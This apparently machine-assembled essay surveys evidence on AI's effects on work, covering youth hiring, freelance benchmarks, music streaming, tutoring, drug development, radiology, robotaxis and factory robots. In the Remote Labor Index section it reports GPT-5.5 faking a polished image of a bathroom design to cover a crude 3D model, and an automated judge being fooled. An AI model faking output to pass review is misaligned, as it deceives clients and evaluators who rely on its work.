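In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, based on a survey of more than 1,000 large employers, forecasts a much milder effect, with AI and other information-processing technology creating 11 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and eliminating 9 million.

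The International Labour Organization expects generative AI to change the tasks in jobs more often than it eliminates jobs. In May 2025 it estimated that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed group, which consists largely of clerical jobs. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global economic growth over the medium term.

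Only the first two forecasts really conflict, and neither is well supported. The Forum surveyed employers before agents could do much, and employers can plan only for the AI they have seen. Amodei gave no calculation, and his company benefits if customers believe its product can replace staff. The period his forecast covers ends in May 2030.

### Customer service, law and finance

AI now answers routine customer questions on its own and suggests replies to human agents for harder ones. In March 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2029 AI would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help. The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. By May 2025 the company was recruiting people again, and its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered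 quality.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known study of the sector. A software company gave 5,172 support agents an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant used a version of GPT-3, so current tools would probably produce a larger gain. People still handle angry customers, exceptions to company policy and problems that nobody has documented.

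In law, AI searches cases, summarises documents and writes first drafts. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that it could automate 44% of legal tasks. In a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students did six legal tasks in a random order, some with OpenAI's o1-preview, some with a legal research tool called Vincent AI and some without AI. Productivity, measured as quality per minute, rose on five of the tasks by 34–140% with o1-preview and by 38–115% with Vincent AI. Students using o1-preview submitted more invented material than students without AI, while those using Vincent AI, which looks up real sources, submitted about the same amount. Lawyers still have to check the citations and answer for them in court, and judges have been fining lawyers for invented cases since 2023.

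Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed banks' technology chiefs and forecast in January 2025 that global banks would cut up to 200,000 jobs, about 3% of their staff, within three to five years. AI can already do some financial analysis. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 company accounts with names and dates removed, and its predictions of whether earnings would rise or fall were correct 60% of the time, compared with 53% for human analysts.

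In accounting, AI sorts transactions into categories and matches them with bank records. Choi and Xie (2025) studied 79 small and medium-sized companies and found that those using generative AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed. The study was not a randomised trial, so the difference may reflect well-run companies adopting AI first. Experienced accountants stepped in when the software was unsure, and a person still has to decide how to treat unusual transactions and sign the accounts.

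### The dispute over young workers

If AI brings beginners closer to the level of experienced staff, companies might hire more of them because each one is worth more, or fewer because AI does the simple work that beginners used to do. US payroll data suggest that companies are hiring fewer beginners.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their payroll study to June 2026 and divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

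By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. (The first version of the paper headlined 13%, but that figure adjusted for each company's overall ups and downs, so comparing it with 19% exaggerates the change.)

A 19% gap can appear even if fewer than 19% of these jobs have disappeared. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five who would have become bookkeepers become electricians instead. The groups now have 95 and 105 people, a gap of almost 10%, although nobody is out of work. Total employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

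The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

As with software developers, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom make all this harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% by mid-2023, and ChatGPT came out during that period, in November 2022. When borrowing gets expensive, companies often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people looking for their first job. Any comparison that starts at ChatGPT's release therefore includes the effects of higher rates and earlier over-hiring as well as those of AI.

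In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that higher interest rates reduce employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August revision adds that the gap remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, and after controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall wasn't just the end of a hiring boom. I find the timing most persuasive, because the gap kept widening into mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

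Other checks are less favourable. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. It also shrinks when the researchers control for education. That could mean demand for graduates fell for some other reason. But AI mostly affects graduates' jobs, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim AI caused the gap.

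Several studies find little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, and the study ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on pay or hours. The Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of US occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT.

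These results mostly concern averages, so they are compatible with the payroll data. If young people in exposed jobs made up 3% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.6%. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) confirms that the use of AI at work is shallow, which is harder to reconcile with the payroll data because such light use seems unlikely to have reduced hiring much in 2023. Employers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, or AI may have caused only the more recent part of the gap.

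Either way, an 11% fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI over three and a half years is much smaller than the loss of half that Amodei warned of.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, the test built from paid freelance projects, measures how often AI can do the work alone rather than assist a person. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three reviewers decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

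The latest scores come from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November, as reported by Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

| Model | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, late 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

With about 240 projects, chance could move the top score by roughly six points either way. The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are therefore too close to rank the two models, but Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead.

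The improvement also lowers the cost of each acceptable result. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. At a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result would cost up to $950, more than the $633 that the average project cost with a human freelancer. At 41.3%, it would cost at most about $363. Clients would also need time and expertise to find and reject the other 59% of the results.

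AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D. Its 3D model was crude, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. A judge has to open the design file to notice this, and current agents are weak at using professional software.

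Longer projects were no harder for AI, unlike in METR's tests. Models finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. A time horizon would therefore be a poor summary of what AI can do in freelance work.

Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that a high score would still not mean AI had automated whole professions, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The projects also exclude work that requires direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring.

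*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI mostly improved continuously across many text-based job tasks at once, with few abrupt jumps. The study used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 tasks. Gradual improvement can still produce the index's fast, seemingly sudden rise, because a project on the index counts only if the whole result is acceptable. If AI's work on most projects gets a little better each month, many of them can become acceptable at about the same time.

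Real clients on Upwork have changed their behaviour more slowly. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Siddiq and Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the job categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. This fits the call-centre result, since experience is worth less to a client if AI helps everyone produce decent work. But OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI, so some freelancers are gaining. The working paper's data end before any model scored above 5% on the Remote Labor Index.

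### Music and news

A large increase in supply doesn't necessarily change what people choose. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for 1–3% of streams. Fraudsters also use software to play AI tracks and collect the royalties, and in 2025 up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. If that share still holds, people listening to AI music account for 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

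In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell AI-generated tracks from human ones in a blind test, so sound quality is unlikely to be the reason AI music has a small audience. Listeners already have decades of music to choose from, and most new songs by people find hardly any audience either. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures don't show how much AI music people would hear on a service that promoted it.

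CISAC, an international body for authors' and composers' societies, forecast in December 2024 that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Deezer's figures offer little support for that forecast in streaming. The risk is probably greater for people who compose background music for adverts and videos, because their customers mainly want something cheap and suitable.

For news publishers, the more immediate threat is losing readers, because AI can answer a question without sending the reader to the article it relied on. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. Part of the difference may be because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle.

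### Tutors and answer machines

In February 2025 Bill Gates predicted that great tutoring would become free and commonplace within ten years. Several trials suggest that AI can already teach well under good conditions. In a 2025 study by Kestin and colleagues, 194 Harvard physics students learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But these were strong students, and the lessons covered only two topics. The students were also tested immediately afterwards, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered later.

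In a later trial, Google and the education company Eedi randomly assigned 165 pupils at five British secondary schools to different kinds of help with maths. Some chatted with a human tutor, while others received messages that Google's LearnLM model wrote and a tutor checked before sending. The tutors approved 76% of the model's messages with little or no change. Pupils who had help from LearnLM then solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had only a human tutor. The trial was small and a tutor checked every message, so it is weaker evidence for replacing tutors than for using AI to let each tutor help more pupils.

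Without that kind of care, AI can harm learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

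Many students had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer and copied it. The tutoring version used the same model, but with teachers' notes on common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of solutions. These changes removed most of the harm, but students who used the tutoring version showed no measurable gain in the exam, despite a 127% gain in practice. Schools that judge AI by the quality of students' homework could therefore mistake a loss of learning for an improvement.

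## Medicine, transport and manufacturing

AI errors in medicine or driving can kill people, whereas a lawyer can discard a badly drafted contract. Regulators therefore want evidence before they let AI act alone in medicine or on the road, and that evidence takes time to collect. Hospitals also need to know who is liable if software misses a tumour, and factory owners have to buy machines and fit them into a working production line. Better models help with some of this, but researchers testing a drug for a slow disease still have to wait for the disease to progress.

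### Decades of biology in a few years

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress in 5 to 10 years, counted from when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, so it is too soon to judge the forecast.

Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come long after they become possible. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least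 ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, because most don't depend on each other and researchers can work on them in parallel.

He accepts that experiments on animals can take months and experiments on people can take years. Developing drugs in parallel produces more of them, but it doesn't get any single drug to patients sooner. If AI made ten times as many successful drugs enter development from now on, new drugs would still reach patients at the old rate until the first of those finished development.

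| Time from design to approval | Drugs approved over ten years, in years of output at the old rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 |
| 7 years | 37 |
| 5 years | 55 |
| 1 year | 91 |

To get 50 years' worth of drugs in ten years, development would have to take less than about five and a half years. (Understanding of biology could advance sooner, since it doesn't need anyone's approval.)

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that better drugs might cut clinical trials to about a year. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for the outcome.

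Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 84% of their Phase 3 trials, the large final ones, succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

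Effective treatments sometimes pass through trials and authorisation quickly. The large trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine began in late July 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The trial produced a clear result within months because so many people were catching the virus. Trials for slow diseases could also speed up if regulators accepted earlier signs of benefit, such as higher bone density instead of fewer fractures. But Teslo notes that getting bone density accepted took 12 years, mostly because of scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process. The objection is therefore strongest for chronic diseases and weaker for diseases whose outcomes appear quickly, such as some cancers.

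### One drug from design to Phase 3

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target protein and to design a molecule that blocks it.

| Step | Dates | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the protein and design the molecule | 2019 to early 2021 | Yes, to about 18 months |
| Safety tests in animals and healthy volunteers | 2021 to early 2023 | No clear sign |
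| Phase 2a trial, 71 patients for 12 weeks | 2023 to 2024 | No |
| Phase 3 trial, 320 patients for 52 weeks | From September 2026 | No |
| Approval, if all goes well | 2029 to 2030 | No sign yet |

In the Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after treatment, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so this is promising but weak evidence.

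On September 9, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. It called the trial the first Phase 3 test of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) describes the design, in which patients at 47 Chinese centres will receive the drug or a placebo and researchers will measure how fast their lung capacity declines over a year. Better AI cannot shorten that year without a different way to measure benefit.

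On this schedule, rentosertib will have taken 10 to 11 years. If choosing the protein and designing the molecule would otherwise have taken four years, AI saved two and a half years out of about 13, or about a fifth. AI could still have a larger effect by producing drugs that fail less often, but one drug isn't enough evidence to tell.

People sometimes credit AI with more than it did. Transformer calls it "a huge stretch" to cite one set of cancer vaccine results as proof that AI now discovers such vaccines, because the first trials began before ChatGPT's launch and laboratory work started years earlier. An early start doesn't rule out AI's involvement, since Insilico used AI to design rentosertib before ChatGPT too. But because drugs now in late trials were designed years ago, they reveal almost nothing about the models of 2026. Most drugs designed with those models won't have Phase 3 results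 until the 2030s.

### What happened to radiologists

Reading medical scans looked much easier to automate, because the images are digital and software can process one in under a second. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

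The ten years have now passed, and the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it had at the start, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The US government expects radiology employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

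Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis. He was much closer to right on that narrower claim. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, writes that models beat radiologists at detecting hundreds of diseases in benchmark tests. But most models detect only one condition in one type of scan, and their performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

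In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and most of the rest supervising scans, teaching, and talking to doctors and patients. The share may be higher today, because many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. If AI took over all the reading and the share were still 36%, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases, and hospitals would need about a third fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. But caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and quicker, cheaper scans encourage doctors to order more.

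Payment rules and liability also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. A hospital that let AI read scans by itself could therefore lose both payment and insurance cover, however accurate the software was. The head of New York's public hospitals thinks AI could already replace many radiologists, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

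### Finding breast cancer

Experience with an earlier generation of screening software is a reason for caution. US clinics adopted it after promising tests, but Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that used it did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

Modern AI has done much better in a large randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 Swedish women, who were assigned either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

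| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The paper also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

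Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI-supported screening, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded.

AI helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms in that time. The expert panel sees a benefit because most of them were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to do harm, and researchers would have to follow the women for years to find out.

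At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial. Later, in September, the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that closes clearly normal cases without a radiologist, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026). About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so this could eventually spare radiologists much of the reading. However, Constantin points out that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software.

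### Driverless taxis

Forecasts for driverless cars failed even more clearly than Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

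Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now runs a commercial robotaxi service on a much smaller scale. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service is open to the public in 14 US cities. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars.

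Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter without a driver, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is about 0.006%. That share would reach 1% in about seven years if Waymo's mileage doubled every year, or in nearly 13 if it grew by 50% a year.

Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that rate, rides double about every 20 months, far more slowly than the time horizon of language models doubles. Growth was uneven, partly because Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. In the third quarter, rides fell by 3% while miles driven rose by 18%, and cars carried no passenger for 48% of those miles.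 Waymo's staff gave remote help about four times per 100 rides, so the service still needs some human labor.

Waymo's safety record is good. A 2025 study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Hubbard reports that collisions in California fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest of the seven quarters on record. That figure isn't comparable to ordinary accident statistics because it includes even the slightest contact, which people rarely report.

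Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. US drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate Waymo's current mileage would produce only two or three a year. Researchers can therefore establish that Waymo causes fewer injuries with a few years of data, but they need much longer to establish how many lives it saves.

The service may already be affecting drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data from the company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other changes in the city could explain some of the decline. Even with a national share of 0.006%, the service can have a real effect in the few places where it operates.

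### Robots in factories

Factories used robots long before language models existed. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. Most of them repeat one programmed movement, such as a weld, in a space arranged around them. Developers now hope to build robots that can learn many tasks and work in places built for people.

Few of these robots do paid work so far. The American company Figure reported in late 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours, which is less than one full-time employee works in a year. Another American company, Agility Robotics, reported that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. In January 2026 Musk acknowledged that Tesla's Optimus robots were not yet doing a significant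 amount of work in its factories, although in 2024 he had expected them to be useful there by 2025.

These jobs are simple, and reliability is still a challenge. A robot that loads 72 parts an hour, the average rate in Figure's numbers, and succeeds 99% of the time would fail about once every 80 minutes. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every 14 hours. Because a failure may stop the whole line, this difference can determine whether the robot is worth buying.

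In January 2026 Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said its humanoid Atlas robots would start sorting parts at its factory in Georgia in 2028 and move on to assembly by 2030. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that there could be a billion humanoid robots by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. Hyundai's schedule is easier to check than that forecast, and it implies a much more gradual change than the one under way in software.

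People disagree about how much progress in language models will help robotics. Optimists argue that language models already have some of the common sense that robots need in addition to dexterity. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a model on both web data and robot data. It succeeded on 62% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. A robot using such a model can work out which object would serve as a hammer without having practised that task.

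But a robot that can identify the right object to pick up may still be unable to handle it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends heavily on touch, and that nobody has a collection of touch data comparable to the text on the internet. Ken Goldberg, another roboticist, calls the general shortage of robot data a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a language model. A thousand robots, each working 20 hours a day, would take 120 years to collect that much data. A fleet of 100,000 would take a little over a year, but companies will buy that many only once the robots are useful.

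Simulation and video of people working could reduce the amount of robot data needed, and nobody knows whether 100,000 years of data is the right target. Language models still misread simple pictures. Better language models should therefore improve a robot's planning sooner than its grip, and most factory jobs need both.
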